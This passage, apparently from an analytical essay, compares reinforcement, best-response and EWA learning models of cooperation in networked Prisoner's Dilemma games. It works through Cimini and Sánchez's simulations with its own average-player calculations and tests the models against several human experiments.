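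Experiments provide some evidence about which kind of mixing people use. Ansari and colleagues compared several models on data from six games, none of them a Prisoner's Dilemma. All the models allowed for differences between people. Some assumed that each player used one rule for the whole game, while others let players switch rules from round to round. A switching model averages the two rules' choice probabilities, weighted by how likely the player is to be using each rule. The researchers fitted the models to the first 70% of each player's choices and used them to predict the rest.

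| Model | Fit, allowing for complexity (closer to zero is better) | Correct predictions of later choices |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | −2,082.1 | 47.0% |
| Belief learning only | −2,017.4 | 43.3% |
| Each player keeps one rule | −1,993.5 | 46.1% |
| EWA | −1,950.5 | 47.1% |
| Players switch rules at constant rates | −1,941.0 | 47.6% |
| Switching also depends on forgone payoffs | −1,925.2 | 48.2% |

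The results suggest that individuals each use both kinds of learning. The evidence for switching over EWA is weaker, because the best switching model predicted only about one more choice in a hundred correctly, and no model was best in every game.

In most of the games, players tended to start with belief learning and move towards reinforcement. In five of the six games, belief learners were more likely to keep using belief learning after missing a better payoff than after choosing the best action. In a coordination game where payoffs depended on the group's median choice, the rates were 94% and 30%.

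In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players miss a better payoff exactly when they cooperate. If the same pattern held there, belief learners would be more likely to keep using belief learning after cooperating than after defecting. The effective γ would then depend on the player's last action, whereas Cimini and Sánchez keep it constant.

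## What the mixing weight does to cooperation and to strategy parameters

Cimini and Sánchez simulated 1,000 players with about ten neighbours each. Each player started with random values of q, p and r, and half of the players cooperated in the first round. The results below are averages over 100 runs.

To see whether it matters who plays whom, they used three kinds of network:

- In a well-mixed population, the links are random and change after every round.
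- In a scale-free network, most players have few neighbours, but a few hubs have very many.
- In a lattice, every player keeps the same ten nearest neighbours.

They tested best response alone (γ = 0), reinforcement alone (γ = 1) and one mixture, with γ = 3/4.

### Best response alone

On every network, players who used only best response all ended up defecting as their q and r fell to 0. Larger steps only sped this up.

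The third parameter, p, does not have to fall, because a player with q = 0 never cooperates again after defecting once. After that defection, p no longer affects what the player does and stops changing.

### Reinforcement alone

With an aspiration level of 1/2, halfway between P and R, players who used only reinforcement settled at about 30% cooperation on all three networks. Their values of q, p and r gathered around stationary values between 0 and 1, which were the same on every network and did not depend on the starting distribution. But nearly as many different strategies survived as there were players.

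Players keep cooperating at this level mainly because defection disappoints them. A defector with ten neighbours is satisfied if at least four of them cooperate, and a cooperator only if at least seven do. If each neighbour cooperates 30% of the time, independently of the others, a defector is disappointed in 65% of rounds and a cooperator in 99%, so both keep trying the other action.

We can work out roughly where this process settles by finding the point where the expected changes are zero, as Izquierdo and colleagues did for two players. Cimini and Sánchez do not give this calculation, but it follows from their formulas. Suppose all players have the same q, p and r, and a share x of everyone's neighbours cooperates, where x is below 1/3. After a defection, there are two possibilities:

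- With probability 1 − q, the player defects again and is disappointed. This raises q by ℓ(0.5 − 1.5x)(1 − q).
- With probability q, the player cooperates and is disappointed. This lowers q by ℓ(1 − 1.5x)q.

The expected change in q is therefore

ℓ × [(1 − q)²(0.5 − 1.5x) − q²(1 − 1.5x)].

After cooperating, the player cooperates again with probability c = px + r. The same reasoning gives an expected change in r of

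ℓ × [(1 − c)(1 − r)(0.5 − 1.5x) − cr(1 − 1.5x)],

and the formula for p is the same with p in place of r. Finally, x has to equal the long-run rate of cooperation that these parameters produce, q/(1 + q − c).

All the conditions hold at x = 0.28, with q = 0.27 and p = r = 0.24. This average player cooperates 28% of the time, close to the 30% in the simulations. If the number of cooperators among ten neighbours varies at random from round to round, the calculation gives 30%. The variation increases cooperation because a satisfied defector lowers q by a fraction of q, which is already small, while a disappointed defector raises q by a fraction of 1 − q, which is much larger.

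Izquierdo and colleagues warn that this kind of calculation describes play well only when learning steps are small, and can mislead about what eventually happens. With A = 1/2, a population in which everyone cooperated would be satisfied and could stay that way forever. But to get there by chance from 30% cooperation, most players would need at least seven cooperating neighbours at the same time, and at 30% a given player has that many in only about 1% of rounds. The 30% level can therefore be treated as stationary for any realistic number of rounds.

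### Other aspiration levels

Higher aspirations led to more cooperation:

| Aspiration level | What satisfies players | Cooperation in the simulations | Does it depend on the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/4 (between S and P) | Mutual defection, or cooperating with at least two cooperators among ten neighbours | None in the well-mixed population | Yes |
| 1/2 (between P and R) | Defecting with at least four cooperating neighbours, or cooperating with at least seven | About 30% | No |
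| 5/4 (between R and T) | Defecting with at least nine cooperating neighbours | About 50% | No |
| Adapts, starting at 1/2 | Changes with experience | About 20% | No |

With A = 5/4, players are nearly always disappointed, so they keep switching between actions. The average-player calculation gives 46% cooperation in this case.

With A = −1/4, mutual defection satisfies everyone and can become permanent. Cooperation can still survive on fixed networks, because clusters of cooperators can form and a cooperator needs only two cooperating neighbours to be satisfied. In the well-mixed population, links change too quickly for clusters to last.

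In the adaptive case, each player's aspiration level moved 20% of the way towards the latest payoff per neighbour (h = 0.2), and the average aspiration stayed between P and R. With these payoffs, a player who cooperates loses half a point per neighbour and gives each neighbour 1.5 points, a net gain of one point. The average payoff per neighbour is therefore about equal to the share of players who cooperate. At 20% cooperation, players earn about 0.2 points per neighbour on average, so the average aspiration should also settle at about 0.2.

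A player who always earned and expected the average would stop cooperating, because defecting would earn them 0.3 points, which would satisfy them. Cooperation survives because earnings vary. A player who has just done well expects more, and is then disappointed by an ordinary round of defection.

### Copying neighbours

Cimini and Sánchez also tested five rules under which players copy a neighbour's q, p and r. These rules generally produced no stationary distribution of strategies, and cooperation usually depended on the network.

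On scale-free networks, hubs can earn more in total because they play more games. Under rules that compare payoffs, their neighbours tend to copy them, so a cooperative hub can become the centre of a lasting group of cooperators. That can't happen in the well-mixed population, where players often ended up defecting.

There were two partial exceptions. When players copied a random neighbour without looking at payoffs, cooperation stayed near its initial level on average, but chance determined which strategy survived. When players always copied their most successful neighbour, q and r clustered around particular values on a lattice but not on the other networks.

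### When the network does matter

Cimini and Sánchez attribute the lack of a network effect under reinforcement to players not looking at one another. This can't be the whole explanation, because a player's payoff still depends on what the neighbours do, and fixed neighbours can influence each other over many rounds.

Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, found that fixed links can help reinforcement learners cooperate. They placed 100 players on a ring and either fixed their positions or shuffled them after every round. Each player learned a single probability of cooperating. When each player had two neighbours and cooperation gave a neighbour six times what the cooperator gave up, players cooperated more on the fixed ring, where cooperators tended to be next to other cooperators. Fixed positions made little difference when the neighbour gained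 only twice what the cooperator gave up, and they helped less as the number of neighbours grew.

In Cimini and Sánchez's game, the benefit is three times the cost and players have about ten neighbours. Their result is therefore consistent with Ezaki and Masuda's, but it does not show that networks never matter to reinforcement learners.

A later model adds social norms to EWA. Vilone and Andrighetto (2018), in *Learning dynamics and norm psychology supports human cooperation*, found that the network did not affect how cooperation developed but did seem to affect how individuals balanced self-interest against norms.

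### The mixture at γ = 3/4

Cimini and Sánchez mixed the two rules with b and ℓ both set to 0.01 and a weight of γ = 3/4 on reinforcement. They tested fixed aspiration levels of 1/2 and 5/4 and an adaptive one. They report that cooperation is "midway" between its levels under best response alone and reinforcement alone when γ is above 1/2, but they show results only for γ = 3/4.

The parameters q, p and r still had stationary distributions, but these were narrower than under reinforcement learning alone. q and r clustered around smaller values, while p did not.

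Best response may not be the main reason for the narrower distributions. The results that Cimini and Sánchez show for reinforcement alone use a learning rate of 0.1, ten times the rate in the mixture. Smaller steps average over more rounds, so players' parameters stay closer to the stationary values. For A = 1/2, a rough estimate of the standard deviation of q is:

| Rule | Learning rate ℓ | Standard deviation of q |
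|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement alone | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| Reinforcement alone | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| Mixture with γ = 3/4 | 0.01 | 0.010 |

Most of the narrowing in this estimate comes from the learning rate.

### Why p does not fall

Best response nearly always lowers r rather than p, because a step down in r reduces cooperation more than a step down in p. This explains why p does not fall, but the average-player calculation suggests p should rise. Reinforcement lowers p when a player cooperates twice in a row and is disappointed, and raises p when a player switches from cooperating to defecting and is disappointed. As best response lowers r, players repeat cooperation less often and switch to defection more often. Reinforcement then raises both p and r, but best response counteracts the increase only in r.

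A high p does not make these players cooperative in practice. With p = 0.8 and r = 0.04, a player who has just cooperated would cooperate again with probability 84% if every neighbour had cooperated, but only about 10% if 7% of them had.

### How cooperation changes with γ

To extend the average-player calculation to the mixture, we need to add the best-response steps. Over a long run, a player switches from cooperating to defecting about as often as in the other direction. The number of rounds in which best response lowers q is therefore about equal to the number in which reinforcement changes it. With A = 1/2 and b = ℓ, the two effects on q balance when

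γ × [(1 − q)²(0.5 − 1.5x) − q²(1 − 1.5x)] = 1 − γ.

The condition for r is similar:

γ × [(1 − c)(1 − r)(0.5 − 1.5x) − cr(1 − 1.5x)] = 1 − γ.

Best response does not normally change p, so its condition has no term for best response:

(1 − c)(1 − p)(0.5 − 1.5x) = cp(1 − 1.5x).

Solving these together gives:

| Mixing weight γ | Cooperation | q | p | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
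| 0.9 | 20% | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| 0.75 | 7% | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| 2/3 or less | 0% | 0 | – | 0 |

Cooperation falls almost linearly, by about 8 percentage points for every 0.1 decrease in γ, and disappears at the threshold γ = 2/3. In EWA, by contrast, a pair of players can go from nearly full cooperation to nearly none when δ crosses its threshold.

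The difference arises because mutual defection strengthens defection in standard EWA but disappoints players in the mixture. The less players cooperate, the more defection disappoints them, so reinforcement pushes them harder towards cooperation and can balance a stronger pull towards defection from best response.

The push has a maximum, though, which determines the threshold. When everyone defects, players earn 0 and have a stimulus of −1/2. If q is close to 0, reinforcement raises it by γ × ℓ/2 per round, while best response lowers it by (1 − γ) × b. Cooperation can recover from near zero only if the first amount is larger, which means that γ must be above

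b / (b + ℓ/2).

With b = ℓ, the threshold is 2/3. It would be 0.29 if b were a fifth of ℓ, and 0.8 if b were twice ℓ. The amount of reinforcement a population needs to keep cooperating therefore depends on how large b is relative to ℓ. The threshold would be 1/2 only if mutual defection moved q as much as a best-response step does, and with b = ℓ mutual defection moves q only half as much.

### Comparing the calculation with the simulations

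At γ = 3/4, the calculation agrees with Cimini and Sánchez that cooperation survives with A = 1/2, but not that it lies midway between the two pure cases. Taking "midway" literally, the three aspiration settings compare as follows:

| Aspiration level | Reinforcement alone, simulated | Halfway to full defection | Average player at γ = 3/4 | Threshold for γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | About 30% | About 15% | 7% | 0.67 |
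| 5/4 | About 50% | About 25% | 20% | 0.58 |
| Adapts | About 20% | About 10% | Close to 0% | Full defection can last at any γ below 1 |

The match is fairly good for A = 5/4, where mutual defection is more disappointing. It is worst in the adaptive case, where players come to expect very little and so have almost nothing to push them away from defection. If 10% of players cooperated, the average aspiration level would be about 0.1, so the average disappointment from defecting could not be much larger. Reinforcement would then raise q by at most about 0.75 × 0.1 × ℓ = 0.075ℓ per round, while best response would lower it by 0.25ℓ.

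Several simplifications in the calculation could explain part of the gap:

- **Neighbourhoods vary.** Some players have more cooperative neighbours than others, and the number changes from round to round. With A = 1/2, however, even a player whose neighbours never cooperated would settle at only about 15% cooperation, and a few cooperating neighbours would reduce this. Ordinary variation therefore can't bring the average up to 15%.
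- **The two rules update at different times.** When a player switches actions, reinforcement and best response change different parameters. This matters in a single round but largely cancels out over a long run when steps are small.
- **Parameters have limits.** A player whose q is below b can't lower it by a full step without going below 0. If such players leave q unchanged, a little cooperation survives even below the threshold. With b = 0.01, it would be around 1%, which is too little to close the gap.

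With smaller best-response steps (b = ℓ/2) and A = 1/2, the threshold would be exactly 1/2 and cooperation at γ = 3/4 would be 16%, almost exactly as Cimini and Sánchez describe. But the smaller steps would also raise cooperation to 31% with A = 5/4, which is more than midway, and would still leave almost none in the adaptive case.

"Midway" may mean somewhere in between, or the simulations may differ from the published formulas in some detail. Either way, the simulations support the claim that cooperation can survive when reinforcement has three quarters of the weight. They do not establish that it survives whenever reinforcement has more than half, and the published formulas suggest that it does not when A = 1/2 and the step sizes are equal.

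### How robust the results are

Cimini and Sánchez varied many other features of the model. The learning rate affected how quickly reinforcement learners' parameters settled, but not the values they settled on. When the rate was close to 1, the parameters changed too much from round to round to settle. Updating less often also affected only the speed. The results held for other population sizes and numbers of links.

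They then added players who always defect to a population of reinforcement learners with A = 1/2. The average-player calculation predicts the effect well:

| Share who always defect | Cooperation in the simulations | Average-player calculation | Learners' q in the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 30% | 28% | 0.27 |
| 20% | 25% | 25% | 0.31 |
| 40% | 20% | 21% | 0.34 |

Cooperation falls less than proportionally to the share of defectors. If 40% of the population always defects and overall cooperation is 20%, the learners who make up the other 60% must cooperate a third of the time, slightly more than they did before. More defectors make defection more disappointing, so the learners try cooperation more often.

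Cimini and Sánchez report that the distributions of q, p and r did not change, but the calculation suggests a modest shift. The learners would compensate even more in the mixture with γ = 3/4. If a fifth of the population always defected, overall cooperation would fall only from 7.3% to 6.6%, according to the calculation.

After each update, one of a player's parameters also had a small chance of mutating, or changing by a random amount. Unless mutations were frequent or large enough to outweigh learning, they had little effect on most results, though they slowed the process and widened the distributions. They also sustained a small amount of cooperation where players would otherwise all have defected. Mutations had the largest effect under a copying rule that makes players more likely to copy neighbours with higher payoffs. Under this rule, cooperation on lattices became unstable even when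 mutations were rare.

Cimini and Sánchez do not report testing the mixture with added defectors, different step sizes or other values of γ. Of these, the step sizes matter most, because the ratio of b to ℓ can determine whether a given γ leads to lasting cooperation or none.

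## Whether people in experiments learn as the mixture says

Cimini and Sánchez designed their simulations to explain experiments in which people played the Prisoner's Dilemma on a network. In those experiments, cooperation fell but did not disappear, the shape of the network made no difference, and people seemed to follow moody conditional cooperation. A learning rule can reproduce these results without being the rule people use.

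### The network experiments

Grujić and colleagues placed 169 students on a virtual 13 × 13 grid with joined edges, so that everyone had eight neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid 7 cents per neighbour, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing. S and P are therefore equal, so defecting against a defector earns no more than cooperating.

The students kept the same neighbours for 47 rounds, then got new ones after every round for 60 rounds, then kept a new set for 58 rounds. Cooperation began above 50% and levelled off after about 25 rounds. It stayed around 20% while the neighbours kept changing. In the last part it began at 32% and soon fell to a similar level.

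More than 70% of the students' actions were consistent with copying the most successful neighbour. But the figure was about as high when the researchers randomly shuffled people's positions on the grid, so chance could account for it.

People also differed a great deal. In the first part, 125 of the 169 students responded to their neighbours, 41 defected always or most of the time, and 3 cooperated always or most of the time. In the last part the numbers were 91, 69 and 9. When Grujić and colleagues simulated a population in which everyone used the same average strategy, overall cooperation was about right, but people's earnings and cooperation rates varied far too little until steady cooperators and defectors were added.

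This counts against the mixture as a description of individuals. Its players all drift towards similar values of q, p and r, so it can't explain why a quarter to nearly half of the students hardly responded to their neighbours.

Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) later ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*. They recruited 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 Spanish high schools, and randomly assigned 625 to a grid with four neighbours each and 604 to an uneven network with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. The payoffs were again 10, 7, 0 and 0.

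On both networks, cooperation began at about 60%, dropped quickly to 40% and then declined slowly to around 30% over 51 rounds. The slow decline came from a growing number of people who rarely or never cooperated. The screen showed what each neighbour had earned, but differences in earnings did not predict what people did next.

The design makes people look moodier than they were, because when a student took more than 20 seconds, the computer chose for them and repeated their previous action nine times out of ten. The computer made about 10% of all choices. When 30% of a student's neighbours on the grid had cooperated, the fitted probability of cooperating was 49.4% after cooperating and 30.5% after defecting, a gap of 19 points. If the computer stepped in equally often after either action, the gap in people's own choices was about 12 points. The computer's choices hardly affected the earlier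 experiment, where it rarely chose for more than 4 of the 169 students in a round.

### How far the network effect is absent

*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) had predicted that the network would make no difference if people played as they had on the first grid. The result is convincing because students were randomly assigned to the two networks. The comparison between fixed and changing neighbours is weaker, because everyone played with fixed neighbours first and had already seen cooperation decline.

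Results from other games are similar. Suri and Watts (2010), in *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, arranged groups of 24 people on five networks, ranging from separate cliques to a random network. The choice of network had no significant effect on how much people contributed.

Ezaki and Masuda point to an exception, a 2014 experiment by Rand and colleagues in which fixed networks increased cooperation when the ratio of benefit to cost was greater than the number of neighbours. The earlier experiments had used lower ratios, as did Cimini and Sánchez's simulations, so the simulated result matches what people do under those conditions. A good model of people would also have to reproduce the increase in cooperation on fixed networks when the benefit is large and neighbours are few.

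### Comparing the strategies

Many learning rules could produce 30% cooperation, so the fitted strategies are a stricter test. The last two rows of the table adapt the average-player calculation to the grid that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues used. These rows are based on the assumptions that each of the four neighbours cooperates independently, the aspiration level is halfway between P and R, and the two rules have equal step sizes.

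| Probability of cooperating | After defecting, if no neighbour cooperated | After cooperating, if no neighbour cooperated | After cooperating, if every neighbour cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grujić and colleagues, first part | 26% | 44% | 60% |
| Grujić and colleagues, last part | 21% | 34% | 98% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, grid | 35% | 46% | 58% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, uneven network | 31% | 48% | 60% |
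| Reinforcement alone, calculated | 35% | 33% | 67% |
| Mixture with γ = 3/4, calculated | 17% | 12% | 78% |

For the grid, reinforcement alone fits people's behaviour better than the mixture in every column. The mixture does worst on people who have just cooperated without any cooperating neighbours. They cooperate again 46% of the time, but the mixture predicts 12%. Best response causes this error because it mainly lowers r. People cooperated about 30% of the time overall, compared with predictions of about 40% under reinforcement alone and 19% under the mixture.

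A different aspiration level or smaller best-response steps would change these numbers, so best response may still play some role. But the comparison suggests that giving best response a quarter of the weight is too much if the steps are equal.

Neither calculation gives the right sign for the difference between the first two columns. With no cooperating neighbours, people cooperated 11 to 18 points more often after cooperating than after defecting, while both calculated strategies cooperate slightly less. Differences between people could explain part of this. Someone who has just cooperated is more likely to be someone who usually cooperates, so pooling everyone's choices creates a gap even if nobody responds to their own last action. Researchers test for statistical significance by shuffling people's positions, which leaves each person's sequence of actions intact, so the test checks the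 response to neighbours but not this gap.

### Whether the model assumes what it explains

Ezaki and colleagues object that moody conditional cooperation is built into Cimini and Sánchez's model. The simulated players start with the parameters q, p and r, and learning only changes their values. If cooperation survives, any players who still cooperate must be moody conditional cooperators of some kind.

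Reinforcement also moves p and r closer together. Suppose a player has p = 0.6 and r = 0.2, and the stimulus moves each parameter a twentieth of the way to 1 or to 0. If both rise, they become 0.62 and 0.24. If both fall, they become 0.57 and 0.19. Either way, the difference shrinks from 0.4 to 0.38, and it keeps shrinking toward zero with further reinforcement.

A player with equal p and r is exactly twice as likely to continue cooperating when every neighbour cooperates as when none do. The representative human values, p = r = 0.4, fit this pattern, but the ratio ranges from 1.3 to 2.9 across the four datasets in the table. Best response can make p and r differ, but it makes the ratio much too high, about 6.6 in the calculation for γ = 3/4.

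Ezaki and colleagues asked whether the pattern could emerge without anyone following a conditional strategy. Their players have a single probability of cooperating, y, and know only their own last action and payoff. They adjust y by the Bush-Mosteller rule, with the tanh stimulus that Masuda and Nakamura used. The table shows the effect of one round on a player who starts at y = 0.5, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and β = 0.4.

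| Own action | Neighbours who cooperated | New y if A = 0.5 | New y if A = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | None | 40% | 17% |
| C | Half | 69% | 40% |
| C | All | 88% | 69% |
| D | None | 40% | 69% |
| D | Half | 12% | 31% |
| D | All | 3% | 8% |

With A = 0.5, players who have just cooperated become more cooperative the more their neighbours cooperated. This effect is indirect: cooperative neighbours raise a player's payoff, and a higher payoff strengthens whatever the player did. For the same reason, y falls after a successful defection. In a running simulation this fall is small, because most players who defect already have a low y. At y = 0.1, the new value is between 0.005 and 0.08. Cooperation therefore rises with neighbours' cooperation after a player has cooperated, but hardly changes with it after a defection, as in the experiments.

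With A = 2, a player with no cooperating neighbours is much more likely to cooperate after defecting than after cooperating, which is the opposite of what people do. Ezaki and colleagues simulated a 10 × 10 grid and found the human pattern only when the aspiration level was between S and P and β was not too small. Changing the network or making a large share of the players permanent defectors had little effect on this result.

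So the two models differ on which payoffs satisfy people. Ezaki and colleagues' model requires aspirations between S and P, the range in which cooperation depended on the network in Cimini and Sánchez's simulations.

Their result has a weakness too, because mistakes may account for much of the simulated cooperation. Players in the simulations carry out the wrong action 20% of the time, so a player who always intends to defect still cooperates in a fifth of rounds. That is about the level that people settled at on the first grid.

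The network experiments can't test the range directly, because S and P were both zero, which leaves no values between them. At an aspiration level of exactly zero, players are never disappointed, but a higher payoff still strengthens their last action more, so the model could produce a similar pattern.

Ezaki and colleagues describe their players as following a noisy form of grim, cooperating until something disappoints them and then mostly defecting. Grujić and colleagues had considered and rejected grim as an explanation of their own data. If their players had followed it, they should have become less likely to continue cooperating as the game went on. But in both parts with fixed neighbours, that probability was about the same in the last 20 rounds as in the first 20. A learner who recovers from disappointment could still produce this result. The larger experiment gives the idea more support,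 since Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues suggest that its slow decline reflects a generalised form of grim.

*Learning dynamics explains human behavior*, by Cimini and Sánchez, supports a narrower claim than its title makes. Reinforcement could maintain moody conditional strategies in people who already use them, whereas most rules based on copying neighbours lead to outcomes that people don't produce. The model does not explain why people's response to their neighbours depends on their own last action, and a simpler rule can produce much the same behaviour.

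### Fitting the models to individual choices

Yutaka Horita and colleagues reported a more direct test in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* (2017). Two hundred students played 20 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma in groups of four. Half kept the same group, and the other half got a new one every round. A cooperator gave up 15 yen, and each of the other three players received 10 yen.

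The same students also played 20 rounds of a public goods game, in which each player decides how much money to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it equally among the players.

Horita and colleagues compared four models: two conditional rules, one of them moody, and two reinforcement rules, one based on Bush-Mosteller and the other on Roth-Erev. The table gives each model's Akaike information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters. Lower values are better.

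| Game and groups | Conditional cooperation | Moody conditional cooperation | Bush-Mosteller | Roth-Erev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, fixed | 2,423 | 2,037 | 1,901 | 1,899 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, changing | 2,279 | 1,869 | 1,522 | 1,611 |
| Public goods, fixed | 1,316 | 715 | 820 | 745 |
| Public goods, changing | 757 | −160 | −218 | −222 |

The reinforcement models did better than the moody rule in three of the four cases, although the average prediction errors of the two were often similar. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the reinforcement models' advantage was largest when groups changed, a condition in which people did not respond to others' cooperation.

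Surprisingly, the fitted aspiration level was below 10 yen, the payoff for cooperating alone and the lowest possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Taken literally, this means that every outcome satisfied people, and a poor payoff still strengthened the action, but by less than a good one. Neither earlier model was designed for this kind of learner. Ezaki and colleagues' range for the aspiration level would be between 10 and 25 yen here, and in the mixture cooperation recovers only if mutual defection disappoints people.

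A learner who is always satisfied mostly repeats past actions, so the good fit may reflect lasting differences between people rather than learning. All participants in a treatment shared the same parameters, but the reinforcement models keep track of each person's history through a running probability or attraction. After someone has defected 15 times in a row, these models give another defection a higher probability than they would after one. The moody rule uses only the last round, so it doesn't distinguish that person from someone who has defected once. A version of the moody rule with separate parameters for each person would be a fairer comparison.

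Behaviour in fixed groups also differed slightly from behaviour on the networks. People's last action changed how often they cooperated overall, but not how strongly they responded to others. A model that explains these data well does not necessarily explain the pattern on the networks.

Horita and colleagues did not test EWA or any belief-learning model. Their Roth-Erev model uses decaying attractions and logit choice, so it is close to EWA with δ = 0. None of the four models used forgone payoffs, so the results can't show whether adding them would improve the fit.

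### A version of EWA with social norms

Realpe-Gómez, Andrighetto and colleagues (2016), in *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior*, did fit a form of EWA to the larger network experiment. They argue that EWA itself is a better model than Cimini and Sánchez's linear mixture, and they add a tendency to follow social norms. After each round, a player's drive to cooperate partly fades and then changes by

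payoff of C − payoff of D + h × norm term,

where both payoffs assume that the neighbours' actions stay the same, and h is the importance of the norm. The norm term has three parts:

- plus 1 if the player cooperated, or minus 1 if the player defected
- an amount that grows with the share of neighbours who cooperated
- a further amount that grows with this share, but only if the player also cooperated.

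The payoff part gives equal weight to received and forgone payoffs, so δ = 1 in EWA terms. This makes it belief learning with accumulated attractions, although Realpe-Gómez and colleagues describe it as giving equal weight to reinforcement learning and belief learning. Defecting on a cooperator gains 3 units in this game, so the payoff part pushes towards defection whenever at least one neighbour cooperates, and only the norm term supports cooperation.

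The model closely matches the decline in cooperation from 60% to about 35% and the different responses after cooperating and defecting. But Realpe-Gómez and colleagues also used those responses to estimate the parameters, and they designed the norm term to include the moody pattern. The term's first part creates the gap between the two lines at zero cooperating neighbours, and its third part makes the strength of people's response to their neighbours depend on whether they last cooperated or defected.

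The first part makes players repeat their last action, whatever its payoff. Realpe-Gómez and colleagues interpret this as people wanting to act consistently with their own beliefs, but it could equally be habit, or a sign that some people cooperate more than others. The always-satisfied learners in Horita and colleagues' fit behave in much the same way, so two quite different models of these games both rely on people repeating their actions.

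Realpe-Gómez and colleagues also explain why such data can't easily distinguish the two kinds of learning. A player's own payoff reveals how many neighbours cooperated, so someone who learns only from payoffs has nearly the same information as someone who watches the neighbours. They suggest experiments in which the two learners would have different information, and models that let the weight on each kind of learning vary.

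### Learning from payoffs in public goods games

Public goods experiments provide better evidence that people can learn from payoffs alone. Contributions usually start high and decline. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* sets out the two main explanations for this decline. People may want to cooperate but become disappointed in others, or they may gradually learn which choice earns them more.

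Burton-Chellew, Nax and West argued for the second explanation in 2015. They found support for directional learning, in which people who have just raised their contributions raise them again if it paid off and lower them if it didn't. Horita and colleagues fitted a version of this rule to their own public goods data, and it did worse than all four of their other models. They attribute the disagreement mainly to the different statistical methods.

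Still, there is good evidence for payoff-based learning of some kind. In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, people learned to earn more even when their partners were computers that played at random. They also did so in groups of 12, and when contributing cost them little because each unit they contributed returned 0.8 units to them. According to *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, a meta-analysis of 237 public goods games by Burton-Chellew and West found that people learned to defect faster when it was easier to see that defecting pays.

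However, this kind of learning reduces cooperation, whereas in the linear mixture reinforcement sustains it. Players who only compare their payoffs with what they earned by contributing more or less will move towards contributing nothing. Players in the mixture also compare their payoffs with an aspiration level, and mutual defection pays less than that. Evidence that people learn from payoffs therefore supports the mixture only if people also become dissatisfied with mutual defection, and Horita and colleagues' estimates suggest that they don't.

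### Beliefs and learning between games

The evidence for belief learning doesn't fully fit the mixture either. In Gill and Rosokha's experiment, people's beliefs about others' whole strategies predicted cooperation, but the best-response part of the mixture depends only on what the neighbours did in the last round.

*The stability of conditional cooperation* concludes that changes in beliefs can't account for declining cooperation by themselves, which is probably right. If beliefs were the whole explanation, people with the same expectations would cooperate as much late in a game as they did early on.

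In Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's model, people learn only how to open each new game. Payoffs in earlier games make them more or less likely to start by cooperating. After the first round, they respond to the previous round's outcome with fixed probabilities. The model predicted cooperation in new data at least as well as models with more parameters and machine-learning methods. Like Cimini and Sánchez's model, it combines reinforcement with a conditional strategy, but the conditional part doesn't change and there is no best response.

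The first network experiment shows some signs of the same division. People's responses to their neighbours changed considerably between the first and last parts of the experiment, and those who had just cooperated became much more sensitive to their neighbours. These responses hardly changed within the last part. Within the first part, the main change was that people became less likely to return to cooperation after defecting.

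The step sizes that Cimini and Sánchez chose would make the mixture too slow to produce even these changes. With b = 0.01 and γ = 3/4, best response can lower a parameter by at most 0.0025 per round, or about 0.12 over a 50-round experiment. In the first experiment, cooperation fell from above 50% to a fairly steady level within 25 rounds.
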